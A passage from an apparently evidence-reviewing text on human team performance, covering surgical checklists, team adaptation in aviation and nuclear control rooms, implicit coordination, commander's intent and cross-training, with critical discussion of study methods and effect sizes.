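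Urbach and colleagues looked for the same effect across Ontario, Canada, in 2014. Their study was the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), with 109,341 patients before hospitals adopted checklists and 106,360 after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain, and complications hardly changed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, includes the Ontario study and others that found little or no effect on deaths.

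| Setting | What hospitals introduced | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Checklist | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Checklist | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Orthopaedic surgery, UK | Checklist and staff education | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Several kinds of surgery, US | Checklist and team training | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The Ontario study was big enough to detect a halving of deaths, so a small sample does not explain its result. One explanation for the difference is that the eight hospitals had more deaths to prevent. Another is that hospitals can adopt a checklist without changing how staff work. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists, and a nurse can tick every box even if nobody is listening. *Surgical checklists* notes that some hospitals have only partly implemented the checklist. The veterans' hospitals, by contrast, trained people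 to talk to one another and kept the programme going.

Surgery was becoming safer anyway. Deaths fell even in the veterans' hospitals that had not yet trained their staff. Comparing a hospital only with its own past would make that whole improvement look like an effect of the checklist.

A benefit was much easier to detect in the crisis simulations. They counted missed steps in emergencies that were certain to happen, and compared each team with itself. The hospital studies counted deaths across all operations, most of which go well whatever the team does. A briefing could greatly improve how teams handle a haemorrhage and still barely change a hospital's death rate. So the Ontario result does not contradict Arriaga's, but it does show that a good result in simulation, or a form that everyone completes, is little evidence of how many lives are saved.

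Randomized trials in real hospitals have not settled the question. Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned some hospitals to team training and found that deaths fell both with and without it, with no detectable difference. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* attributes this result to flawed methods, because staff and assessors knew who had received the training. But that knowledge more often exaggerates a benefit than hides one. The bigger problem is that the results are too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or considerable harm. *StOP?* (2022) describes a later trial of short briefings during the operation itself, in which the surgeon pauses to tell the team how things stand, what comes next and what might go wrong, and then invites questions.

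### What a useful briefing contains, and how long it lasts

*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that compared 72 training programmes with no training. On average, the programmes had a medium-sized effect on both teamwork and performance. By convention, that is about half a standard deviation, enough for the average trained team to outperform roughly seven in ten untrained ones. But the programmes ranged from lectures to simulators, so the average is little help in deciding what to put in a briefing.

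The best evidence on what leaders should say in a briefing comes from Burke's follow-up to the tank experiment, which Zaccaro describes. Burke varied what the leaders told their teams. Members had more similar and more accurate models when leaders linked signs in the environment to the right responses, and teams adapted best when leaders also gave the reason for each link. Knowing the reason helps in a surprise because people can judge when the instruction no longer applies. For example, a platoon told only to close up when it sees dust will do so even under artillery fire, when closing up is a mistake. It can recognize the mistake if it also knows that the purpose is to protect lone tanks from ambush.

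Goals and roles are the least controversial things to cover in a briefing. Zaccaro quotes advice that a team should meet before the work to confirm its strategy, clarify roles and discuss the events it expects. Stout and colleagues add that members need to know what to do if a solution fails or necessary information is missing. In *Improving operating room safety*, the surgeon briefs the team on how the operation should go, what equipment it will need and what difficulties are likely, and encourages anyone who sees an error to speak up.

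A briefing should probably also settle who decides what, though none of these studies tests that separately. For example, a surgeon might say, "We're removing the tumour in one piece. It's close to a large vein. If the vein tears, I'll press on it and stop cutting, because the anaesthetist will need time to give blood. The anaesthetist decides when we start again." That takes a few seconds and covers the goal, the most likely departure from the plan, the reason for the response and who makes the next decision.

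Briefings don't help every team member equally or improve every aspect of teamwork. *Interventions to facilitate interprofessional collaboration in the operating theatre* (2022) describes two studies of briefings combined with team training. In one, communication improved for surgeons and anaesthetists but not for nurses. In the other, teamwork improved only for nurses. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* (2020) reports that physician-led briefings in trauma care improved scores for leadership but not for other aspects of teamwork, and helped teams complete more tasks only in some scenarios.

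It is uncertain how quickly the benefit fades, because the tank and Gunship experiments tested people soon after they prepared. The most direct figures come from Forse and colleagues' study of a hospital where the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent within nine months of team training, but had risen to 1.5 per cent a year after that. The study had no comparison group, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the training.

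Sometimes people stop doing what they learned. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* follows a department that introduced briefings before each day's operations and debriefings afterwards. Years later, staff still held briefings on about 90 per cent of operating days, and on all 15 days that observers checked in October 2014. Debriefings never covered more than half of the days and stopped within six months. Staff finished work at different times, and debriefings seemed less urgent because they would not affect that day's patients. Preparation for a crisis that may be years away also has no immediate effect to make it seem urgent.

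## How do teams adapt when their routine stops working?

Plans and checklists cover only events that someone anticipated. When something else happens, a team may have to change how it works during the event, which researchers call team adaptation. A well-practised routine can make this harder. In January 1982, the crew of Air Florida Flight 90 went through their usual checklist before taking off from Washington in a snowstorm. When the first officer read out the item for the anti-ice system, the captain answered "off", as he would on most days in Florida. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac River moments after take-off.

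### Routine and adaptive expertise

In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki described two kinds of expert. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately but have only modest success with new ones. Adaptive experts can also modify a procedure, or invent one when nothing they know works. According to the encyclopedia entry on expertise by Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman, adaptive experts can do this because they understand why their procedures work, so they can imagine what would happen if they changed a step. This fits the finding that tank platoons adapted best when their leaders gave a reason for each instruction.

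*Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which Barnett and Koslowski gave restaurant managers, business consultants and college students unfamiliar, made-up problems about running a restaurant. The consultants did best, even though the managers specialised in restaurants. The managers tended to rely on their own past experience, while the consultants used broad concepts such as price point and target market. But the study was small, and the consultants may have done better simply because they had more practice at discussing hypothetical cases.

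Hatano and Inagaki thought the kind of expert someone becomes depends largely on their work. People who make the same product for years become fast and accurate, while those who must keep up with changing fashions learn to apply their knowledge flexibly. Discussion and argument, freedom from urgent pressure for results, and colleagues who value understanding also help people develop this flexibility. Emergency teams can have that freedom only between emergencies.

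A team can become faster and more adaptive at the same time. Paletz and colleagues studied the science team for NASA's two Mars rovers, which had more than 100 members and had to cope with unexpected events and dwindling resources. Over the first 90 days of the 2004 mission, the team cut its planning meetings from 8.5 hours a day to about two. Measures of both routine and adaptive expertise rose, while the novelty of the team's work varied randomly. The study followed only one team and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish what caused the improvement.

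### The adaptation cycle

*Understanding team adaptation* (Burke et al., 2006) proposed an influential model of how teams adapt. In this model, a team notices a sign that something has changed, works out what the sign means, makes a plan and carries it out. The team then learns from the result, which affects how it handles the next change.

The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 went through most of this cycle in a few minutes. In January 2009, the aircraft hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, recognized what had happened, judged that the aircraft could not reach an airport and chose to land on the Hudson River. He flew the aircraft while the first officer tried to restart the engines. Much of the learning came later, when investigators recommended a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

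Burke and colleagues count a change as adaptation only if it turns out well for the team, which makes it true by definition that adaptation helps. Later researchers have therefore tried to measure what a team does separately from how well it performs.

Georganta, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *The Four-Phase Team Adaptation Process*, tested whether the phases follow the proposed order. They surveyed 23 teams of engineering students three times during an eight-week project to design a recycling product. Students who reported more of one phase also reported more of the others. The results were consistent with teams assessing the situation, then planning, then acting, but learning was related to all three of those phases, not just to action. *Diving Deep into Team Adaptation* (2021) also suggests that teams move back and forth between phases, which is plausible because a crew can learn something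 as soon as a step fails. The student survey is weak evidence for any sequence, however, because students who liked their team may have rated everything highly.

Georganta, Stracke and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation*, observed teams instead of asking them what they did. In the first of two experiments, 72 teams of four defended a spaceship in a game. Raters scored from recordings how well each team carried out the four phases of adaptation when it met a stronger enemy than before. Teams with higher scores tended to win sooner, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.29. The raters could presumably see which teams were winning, which may have influenced their scores.

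### What the better crews do

Mary Waller, who studies teams in organizations, has observed professional crews in simulators. Her 1999 study of airline crews examined when and how they adapted. Georganta and colleagues cite it as evidence that how long a crew takes to assess a nonroutine event affects its performance. Timing could matter because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew works out what is wrong, so a delay leaves fewer options.

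*Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance* (Waller, Gupta and Giambatista, 2004) compared how 14 nuclear power plant control room crews behaved while monitoring the plant, doing routine work and handling nonroutine events. Better and worse crews behaved much the same in the first two situations, but in nonroutine events they differed significantly in how they collected information and built a shared mental model. An inspector who watched only routine work might therefore have trouble telling which crews would cope with a crisis.

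Researchers who study the similarity of team members' mental models usually measure what members know before the task begins, whereas Waller and colleagues watched crews develop a common understanding during the event. A crew that has trained together for years may still have to work out as a group what a particular set of alarms means.

Teams can build that understanding without long discussions. In *The benefits of flexible team interaction during crises*, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) recorded what 14 nuclear crews said and did in a simulated crisis, then used software to search for recurring patterns. One such pattern might be a supervisor asking for a pressure reading, an operator giving it and the supervisor repeating it back. The better crews had fewer, shorter and less complex patterns.

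Stachowski and colleagues observed 61 licensed operators during the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis in an exact replica of their own control room. In the better crews, each interaction pattern involved fewer people and less back and forth. These crews were also more directive and less inclusive, contrary to the common advice to involve everyone in a decision. Stachowski and colleagues recommended training crews to be brief without losing shared knowledge.

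When the researchers went back to the recordings, they noticed that the weaker crews let the written protocol determine how they understood the event. The stronger crews used the protocol as a tool and also interacted in ways it did not prescribe. This is consistent with the good results for crisis checklists in surgery, which also depend on the team choosing the right checklist.

The evidence for flexible interaction is thin. The difference in the number of patterns had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about eight times in 100, above the usual limit of five. All the operators were men from one plant. Earlier research by Kanki and colleagues had instead found that better air transport crews varied their communication less. Waller worked on both studies of 14 nuclear crews, so the studies may have used some of the same crews, which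 would mean they are not independent evidence.

Stachowski and colleagues also compared crews only during a crisis, so they could not tell whether short, simple patterns would help in routine work too. A later simulator study of airline crews, *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts*, compared routine and nonroutine situations and found that different features of a crew's interaction predicted good performance in each. A way of talking that works well on an ordinary flight may therefore not suit an emergency.

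### Revising the mental model

A team can still share a mental model after it has stopped fitting the situation. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) treats this as a central problem when a team's task changes. For example, firefighters who keep a door shut to starve a fire of air need to revise what they expect to happen if a large lithium battery is burning, because it can keep heating itself without outside air.

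In *Mental model updating and team adaptation*, Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu (2013) changed teams' task partway through a laboratory study and measured how much members updated their mental models in response. Teams that updated more performed better after the change. New ways of interacting accounted for this effect, which suggests that updating a model helps when it leads the team to work differently.

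They found no evidence that teams whose models were more similar or more accurate at the start updated them more. Good preparation may therefore give a team a useful picture of the task without making the team readier to change it. As in the earlier studies, though, ability could explain both the better updating and the better performance.

This result seems to conflict with the tank experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which mental models predicted performance more strongly in a new environment. One possible explanation is that most of what the tank teams had learned still applied. When a change makes old knowledge wrong, having learned it well helps a team less.

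Incentives also affect whether teams revise their models. In *Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, researchers assigned Chinese university students to 62 teams of three for a card game, with rewards that encouraged cooperation within some teams and competition within others. Cooperative rewards helped members update their shared models, while competitive rewards hindered them. The shared models also stopped predicting performance once the environment became uncertain, contrary to the pattern in the tank experiment.

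Experts may be especially slow to update their mental models. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a theory that experts develop powerful mental models and keep them until something such as a failure makes them look again. ShadowBox training tries to prompt that re-examination without a real failure. Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Trainees read a scenario, rank the possible actions and write down their reasons. They then compare their answers with those of experts and look for anything they missed that the experts noticed.

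In a trial with 59 US Marines, three hours of this training brought trainees' rankings 28 per cent closer to the experts' than those of a control group. The scenarios concerned tense meetings with civilians. The trial tested individuals, not teams. Its measure, agreement with experts, is useful when the experts understand the situation, but it does not show whether trainees could recognize when the experts' own model no longer worked.

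### Practising with disruptions

If adapting depends on how people interact, a team might learn to adapt by having its usual interaction disrupted. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested this in *Training adaptive teams* (2010) by assigning 26 teams to one of three kinds of training for flying a simulated drone. Some teams received traditional, procedure-based training, and some received cross-training, in which members learn their teammates' duties. The rest received perturbation training, in which trainers disrupted how members coordinated. For example, a trainer might cut the link between two people so they have to send messages through a third.

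Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how it handled new situations. The teams trained with disruptions significantly outperformed the others in two of the three. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the other, and teams trained in procedures adapted least well. In ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke called the result somewhat surprising, because many people assume cross-training best prepares a team to adapt.

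Cross-training increased members' shared knowledge of teamwork, yet cross-trained teams did worse in two of the tests than teams that had practised coping with disruptions. This supports Cooke and Gorman's view that team cognition lies more in interaction than in shared knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if researchers with no stake in that theory had found the same result. The groups were also small, averaging eight or nine teams each.

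Georganta and colleagues' spaceship experiment gives a reason to doubt that experience with disruptions helps teams handle a new one. Half the teams faced a different disruption in each of three rounds, such as losing a teammate or having to operate the guns in a new way. The other half played three ordinary rounds. Both groups then faced the stronger enemy and performed equally well. The correlation between facing earlier disruptions and performance in the last round was 0.00.

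Georganta and colleagues suggest that any practice together may have prepared the teams, or that those who had already adapted three times were tired. The last round may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the average score was 3.1 out of 4. The disruptions also matched the test less closely than the drone teams' did. Learning to manage without a teammate may not help much against a stronger enemy, whereas the drone teams practised changing how they passed information and may have needed that skill again. A trainer who wants teams to adapt probably has to choose disruptions that exercise skills they will need.

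### Different kinds of change

Christian, Christian and colleagues (2017), in their meta-analysis *Team adaptation in context*, examined whether the kind of change made a difference. They separated changes outside the team, such as a new environment, from changes inside it, such as a member leaving, and temporary changes from lasting ones. They found that good team processes and team cognition were both associated with better performance after a change, but the strength of the link between processes and performance depended on the kind of change.

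According to Georganta and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that teams have more difficulty with internal changes than external ones. This makes sense for a team whose members rely on predicting one another. A departure removes some of the crew's knowledge of its own members and forces the others to divide the work again, while a new enemy leaves that knowledge intact. The meta-analysis also found that teams that had performed well under routine conditions tended to do better after a change. Routine competence may therefore help a crew adapt even if, as in Waller's nuclear study, good and poor crews behave similarly on an ordinary day.

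Whether adapting well helps a team can also depend on how success is measured. In their second experiment, Georganta and colleagues asked 72 teams of three to make two marketing posters for a smartphone. During each task, the team temporarily lost either a member or its supplies. On the second poster, teams that were better at assessing the change, planning and acting made more creative posters but chose worse arguments to put on them. The standardized coefficients, which run on roughly the same scale as a correlation, were 0.30 for creativity and −0.40 for the choice of arguments. The researchers suggest that teams may have focused on one part of the job at the expense of the other.

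That could happen in a real emergency if the most visible problem takes all the team's attention. It also limits general advice about adaptation, because a team can follow every step of the cycle and still neglect something important. *A Stimulus-Based Model of the Team Adaptation Process* (2024) argues that researchers have lumped together changes that require different responses. It proposes that a team first detect the change, then judge how urgent it is and how long it will last. A team might cover the work of a member who is gone for an hour, but should probably reorganize if that member is gone for good.

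### How new were the conditions?

Researchers use "novel" and "nonroutine" for changes of very different sizes. In most of these studies, teams kept the same goal, and most of their working methods still applied.

| Study | What was new | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stachowski and colleagues, nuclear crews | A simulated crisis | The control room and the operators' jobs |
| *Training adaptive teams*, drone teams | New situations in three of nine missions | The simulator and the kind of mission |
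| Georganta and colleagues, spaceship game | A stronger enemy | The goal and the basic rules |
| Georganta and colleagues, posters | A member or supplies missing for six minutes | The product and the goal |

The nuclear crews had a written protocol for their crisis, so although the event was rare, someone had foreseen at least part of it. Conditions changed even less in the survey of engineering students. On a scale from 1 (no incidents that led to a change) to 5 (a lot), the teams averaged 1.9 in the second week of the project and 1.5 in the last.

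*Adaptive Team Behaviors for Coping with Unexpected and Unknown Situations* comes closer to a real surprise. Researchers observed eight Swiss nuclear crews in a simulator as they dealt with a situation for which they had no operating procedure, and used what the successful crews did to design a method for guiding others. But the crews were at their annual training, where they would expect something to go wrong more than on an ordinary working day. A crew that notices trouble must also act on it. The crew of Flight 90 talked about the snow and ice before take-off, and the first officer questioned the instrument readings as the aircraft gathered speed, but they left the anti-ice system off and went ahead with the take-off.

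## How do teams coordinate under stress without talking much?

In an emergency, team members have more to tell one another and less time to say it. Requests are especially disruptive. If a pilot needs to know how much fuel is left, she has to break off what she is doing to ask, and the first officer has to stop, find the figure and answer. If he had realized she would need it, he could have read it out at a convenient moment. Researchers say she "pulls" the information in the first case and he "pushes" it in the second.

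Pushing information usually counts as implicit coordination, even though the first officer speaks, because he acts on a prediction rather than a request. Some researchers reserve the term for acting together without overt communication.

*Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (Ramón Rico and colleagues, 2008), an influential account, divides implicit coordination into anticipation (predicting what the task and teammates will require) and dynamic adjustment (continually changing one's own actions to fit). *Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a firefighter unrolling a hose up a staircase. Without being asked or discussing it, the firefighter estimates how much hose the colleagues near the fire will need and places the couplings between lengths where they can't catch on the handrail.

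On this account, members need both their mental models and a "team situation model", a common understanding of what is happening now, to predict one another. Footballers may all know how to counter an attacking opponent, but they can anticipate one another's passes only if they also agree that today's opponent is attacking. A well-prepared team could therefore still lose its ability to coordinate with little talking if its members interpret the situation differently.

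### Measuring anticipation

The anticipation ratio is the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. In this invented example, a ship's crew has a calm ten minutes followed by a busy ten minutes.

| | Calm period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passing on information | 40 | 30 |
| Requests for information | 20 | 6 |
| Anticipation ratio | 40 / 20 = 2 | 30 / 6 = 5 |
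| Unprompted messages, if each request got one answer | 20 | 24 |
| All messages | 60 | 36 |

The crew exchanged 40 per cent fewer messages in the busy period because its members made and answered fewer requests. They volunteered slightly more information.

A high ratio is not always a good sign, because it also rises when people are too overloaded or too timid to ask for something they need, or when they keep announcing things nobody needs. Ratios from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers calculate them differently. Butchibabu and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, describe the ratio as all communications divided by requests, which would give 3 and 6 for the crew above.

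Butchibabu and colleagues also studied what kind of information is worth volunteering. Thirteen teams of four searched a simulated building for coloured blocks. They could not see one another and could communicate only through preset messages. In the hardest task, they had to deliver six blocks in a fixed order of colours. The five fastest teams sent relatively more messages about what they would do next, and relatively fewer about what had just changed, than the five slowest. This makes sense, because a teammate who knows that someone is fetching the red block can start looking for the blue one. But the researchers did not tell any team what to send, so the faster teams may simply have been more capable.

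Similar mental models may not be the reason members volunteer information. Hoeft tested this with 60 pairs who planned routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle, varying both how similar the partners' models were and how similar the partners believed them to be. The best predictor of whether someone began to coordinate implicitly was the quality of that person's own model of the task, rather than actual or perceived similarity. A person who understands the task well can apparently work out what a partner needs even if the two think about it differently. Pairs who overestimated or underestimated how much they shared tended to talk more, so such mistakes may reduce how much talking a pair can avoid.

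### Training naval teams to anticipate

The best-known attempt to teach implicit coordination is an experiment that Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty published in 1999. It was part of a research programme on decisions under stress that the US Navy started after disasters such as the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Twelve teams of five, almost all of them military officers, worked in a simulator of a cruiser's combat information center, the room where the crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft and decides which are threats. The researchers made some scenarios more stressful by adding more ships and aircraft and making them harder to identify.

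Each team completed one calmer and one more stressful scenario, received its training, and then did two more. A control group got no relevant training. A second group learned to recognize signs of stress in teammates and to adapt, for example by offering information or help before anyone asked. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised in the simulator. A third group had the same training, and each team's leader also gave a short report on the situation every three minutes. Teammates then needed to mention only what differed from the report.

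Lonnie Green, a naval officer who took part, analysed the observers' ratings in a 1994 thesis, *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. It gives these averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 |
| Adaptation training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 |
| Adaptation training and situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 |

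Ratings of teamwork rose by similar amounts. Green calculated that differences this large between the groups would arise by chance in only about one in 90 experiments. But the calculation treats each team's two later scenarios as separate evidence, when each group had only four teams. The trained teams also had two extra practice scenarios, which may explain some of their improvement.

The effect of the situation reports is hard to judge. Teams in that group gained only slightly more than those with training alone, but they had scored more than a point higher before training and so had less room to improve. That early lead arose mainly because observers at one of the two sites rated them much higher than the other teams. Green notes the usual advice to have the same observers rate every team without knowing which training each received.

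Theory predicts that implicit coordination helps most under stress, but the two accounts of the experiment conflict on this. Serfaty's chapter *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (1996) reports that the training helped especially under high stress, and links the improvement to a large shift towards anticipating teammates' needs. Green found no significant effect of stress. Teams with training alone improved more in the calmer scenarios than in the stressful ones, while teams that also had situation reports improved equally in both. The two accounts may have used different measures. The experiment is reasonable evidence that teams can learn to coordinate better, but weaker evidence that the benefit grows with stress.

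### Talking early

Teams that coordinate with little talk in a crisis may have discussed what to do beforehand. Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, studied what airline crews said to one another in flight simulators. Captains of the better crews talked about the problem and the plan while there was still time, and their crews needed less discussion later. For example, a captain might say during a quiet stretch, "If the crosswind is too strong, we'll divert to the northern airport. You get the weather there and I'll fly." If the captain says "We're diverting" an hour later, the first officer already knows where they are going and that his or her job is to get the weather.

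According to a summary quoted in Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work*, captains of crews that made fewer errors stated more plans, and requested and used more information when making decisions. Requesting more information would lower a crew's anticipation ratio, so a low ratio over a whole flight might reflect good preparation. Researchers need to know when a crew asked for information as well as how often. First officers in the weaker crews tended to be more explicit than those in the better crews, perhaps to make up for what their captains didn't say.

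These studies do not prove that early talk reduces errors, because better captains may also be better pilots. *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness* (Perla, Markowitz and colleagues, 2000) does support one part of the explanation, that talk helps build a common picture. In its experiment, six teams of four hunted for three missile launchers hidden on a grid of 25 squares, with each player controlling different means of searching. The researchers varied how the players could communicate and whether they had a shared display. Both significantly affected how far a team's members agreed on where the launchers were. Text chat worked about as well as speech.

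### Commander's intent

Armies face the same problem over longer distances. When something unexpected happens, a commander at headquarters needs information from the officers on the spot just when they are busiest, as Shattuck and Woods (2000) point out in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*. To avoid that exchange, the commander can briefly state before an operation what it is for and how things should stand at the end, so that subordinates can change the plan without asking. This statement is called the commander's intent. For example, a company might have orders to hold a bridge to keep the enemy from crossing a river. If its officers know that purpose and find the bridge already destroyed, they can guard the nearest ford instead.

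The US Army added commander's intent to its main field manual in 1982. According to Military Review (2000), the idea came from a German tradition in which commanders knew their subordinates personally and trusted them to act. The 1993 manual left out the trust and personal knowledge and focused on what a statement of intent should contain. Officers still see commander's intent as protection against broken communications. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that commanders have a greater duty to make their intent clear when an enemy may disrupt their links to their forces.

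A good statement of intent is hard to write. Military Review printed a brigade commander's statement that consists mostly of instructions to each unit, which leaves subordinates little room to adapt. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit should do, the frustrated brigade commander told him to handle one task because otherwise another unit could not get through. That answer was arguably clearer about his intent than the written statement.

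Shattuck and Woods tested how well commanders communicate intent in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent, and four company commanders used these to write their own orders. The researchers then presented everyone with two unexpected situations. In one, the enemy had blocked the company from carrying out its mission. In the other, the company had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders should do, then watched videos of them thinking aloud about their choice.

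The battalion commanders judged that the company commander's decision matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases (53 per cent). In three of those cases, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In three more, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander intended, but he accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines." Without these six, the figure falls to 11 of 32 (34 per cent).

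Company commanders whose decisions matched their commander's intent first checked where friendly and enemy forces were, and referred to the statement of intent. Most of those who failed did not refer to it. Some held rigidly to their original mission, some refused to act without more information, and some understood a term such as "delay" differently from their commander. Even the successful ones said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. A statement of intent may let a subordinate act without calling headquarters, but two companies cannot use it to predict each other's actions. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, brigade commanders had so much freedom that they failed to coordinate, and one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

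The result is discouraging because these officers had a week to study their orders and worked in an organization that makes an unusual effort to communicate intent. But the study had no comparison group without intent statements, so the statements may have helped even though they often failed. The study also measured agreement with the commander, and an officer who departed from the commander's expectations might sometimes have made the better decision.

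Commanders can probably improve on 34 per cent by discussing surprises in advance. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, gave company leaders a folding card for this purpose. The leader makes up a scenario, asks "What if?" and has each subordinate explain the reasons for their answer. The leader can then explain where their own thinking differs. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, two hours of this increased agreement about the commander's intent, but that doesn't show whether the teams would act better in a real surprise.

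### When a team has to talk more

Implicit coordination works only while members' predictions are right. If the task changes and their mental models don't, teammates may keep offering help that nobody needs. For example, if the pilot has decided to land immediately, a first officer who still expects a long diversion will go on reading out fuel figures. A request or an open disagreement would expose the mistake, but a team that has learned to manage without them has fewer chances to discover it.

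Rico and colleagues' 2011 review cites studies of anaesthetists and pilots, which found that teams coordinate more explicitly in unexpected situations and that this makes them more effective. It also cites research on action teams, such as emergency crews, in which implicit coordination usually worked well until something unexpected happened. After that, teams that talked more did better than those that kept relying on implicit coordination. Rico and colleagues therefore expect good teams to talk openly while planning, coordinate more quietly while the plan works, and talk openly again if conditions change.

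Some medical teams keep talking. For a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Cruz-Panesso observed military medical teams in three simulations. Both good and poor teams relied mainly on trust in the leader, situation awareness and explicit communication.

This evidence seems to conflict with the study of nuclear control rooms, in which the better crews had shorter and simpler exchanges during a crisis. One possible reason is that those crews had a written protocol, which meant that much of their shared knowledge still applied. Brief exchanges can also be explicit. For example, a team member can say "Stop, this isn't a fuel leak" in two seconds, and everyone will know to abandon the current explanation.

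More recent research tracks coordination from moment to moment. *Coordination restructuring in team training* (David, 2026) measured how predictable the sequence of behaviour was in emergency medical teams before and after training. The better teams spent more time in orderly coordination but also moved between order and disorder more often. When their coordination became disordered, they kept to some standard procedures but also spoke up and checked on one another without being asked. The weaker teams showed less of this initiative.

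## Does learning one another's jobs help?

A person needs to know something about a teammate's work to anticipate what the teammate will do. Cross-training tries to supply that knowledge by teaching team members one another's duties. In experiments, it has usually made members' mental models more similar, but its effect on performance is less certain. Most of the evidence comes from students doing simulated jobs they could learn in a laboratory session.

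### Being told, watching and doing

Cross-training has three levels. Positional clarification means telling people about a teammate's job, positional modelling means letting them watch someone do it, and positional rotation means having them do it themselves. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, might hear a talk about what paramedics do, ride along with a crew for a shift, or play a paramedic in a simulator.

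Researchers call what the dispatcher learns "interpositional knowledge". It should improve timing, because a dispatcher who has seen a crew carry a patient downstairs knows not to radio them while they are lifting. It should improve information sharing, because the dispatcher will think to ask callers whether the patient is upstairs and tell the crew before they choose what equipment to take in. It should also improve backup, which means helping teammates who have too much to do. A dispatcher who knows how a resuscitation goes can tell from a crew's clipped replies that two people are not enough, and send a second ambulance.

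How well team members need to learn one another's jobs probably depends on what the team wants from it. A talk may be enough to teach them what information a teammate uses. It is harder to learn from a talk when to interrupt that teammate, since few job descriptions mention the moments when a person can't listen. People need to have practised a teammate's work before they can take it over.

Factories often cross-train workers mainly so that they can cover for one another. According to UC San Diego's *Cross training*, Bokhorst, Slomp and Molleman simulated several cross-training policies for manufacturing teams in 2004 and found that the best one depended on the production layout. That finding is useful for planning shifts but has little bearing on whether teammates anticipate one another.

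### Experiments that found a benefit

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male students to teams with or without cross-training and gave them either a light or a heavy workload. Cross-trained teams had better teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on workload, although they had predicted it would.

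Two years later, *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) reported a study of 40 three-person teams working on a simulated radar task. Members of the cross-trained teams had taken turns in one another's positions, and they knew more about one another's roles. This time, cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. The researchers took this as a sign that cross-training lets teams coordinate implicitly, since a busy team has less time to talk.

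Both experiments were too small to settle whether workload makes a difference. Even if the 80 students worked in pairs, there were only 40 teams, or ten for each combination of training and workload.

McEwan and colleagues converted both experiments' results into effect sizes, the differences between trained and untrained teams in standard deviations. The ranges in this table assume 40 teams in each experiment, half of them cross-trained.

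| Experiment | Measure | Effect of cross-training | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpe and colleagues | Teamwork | 0.45 | −0.18 to 1.08 |
| Volpe and colleagues | Performance | 0.88 | 0.23 to 1.53 |
| Cannon-Bowers and colleagues | Performance | 0.46 | −0.17 to 1.09 |

An effect of 0.88 would put the average cross-trained team ahead of about eight in ten untrained ones. McEwan and colleagues give narrower ranges, apparently because they counted people instead of teams. A team's three members share one result, so 40 teams provide 40 separate results, not 120. When each team counts once, only the range for the 1996 performance result clearly excludes zero. The 1998 figure presumably also averages the busy and quiet conditions, which would hide a larger effect in the busy one.

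In *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002) tried to trace how cross-training works, using two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49. Cross-training made members' models of team interaction more similar in both experiments. Teams with more similar models coordinated better, and teams that coordinated better performed better. The experiments gave different results on how in-depth the training had to be to improve the models, so they don't show whether doing a teammate's job is worth the extra time compared with watching it.

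The evidence is stronger for the training's effect on mental models than for the effects of those models, because the researchers controlled the training but, as in the tank experiment, not the resulting models.

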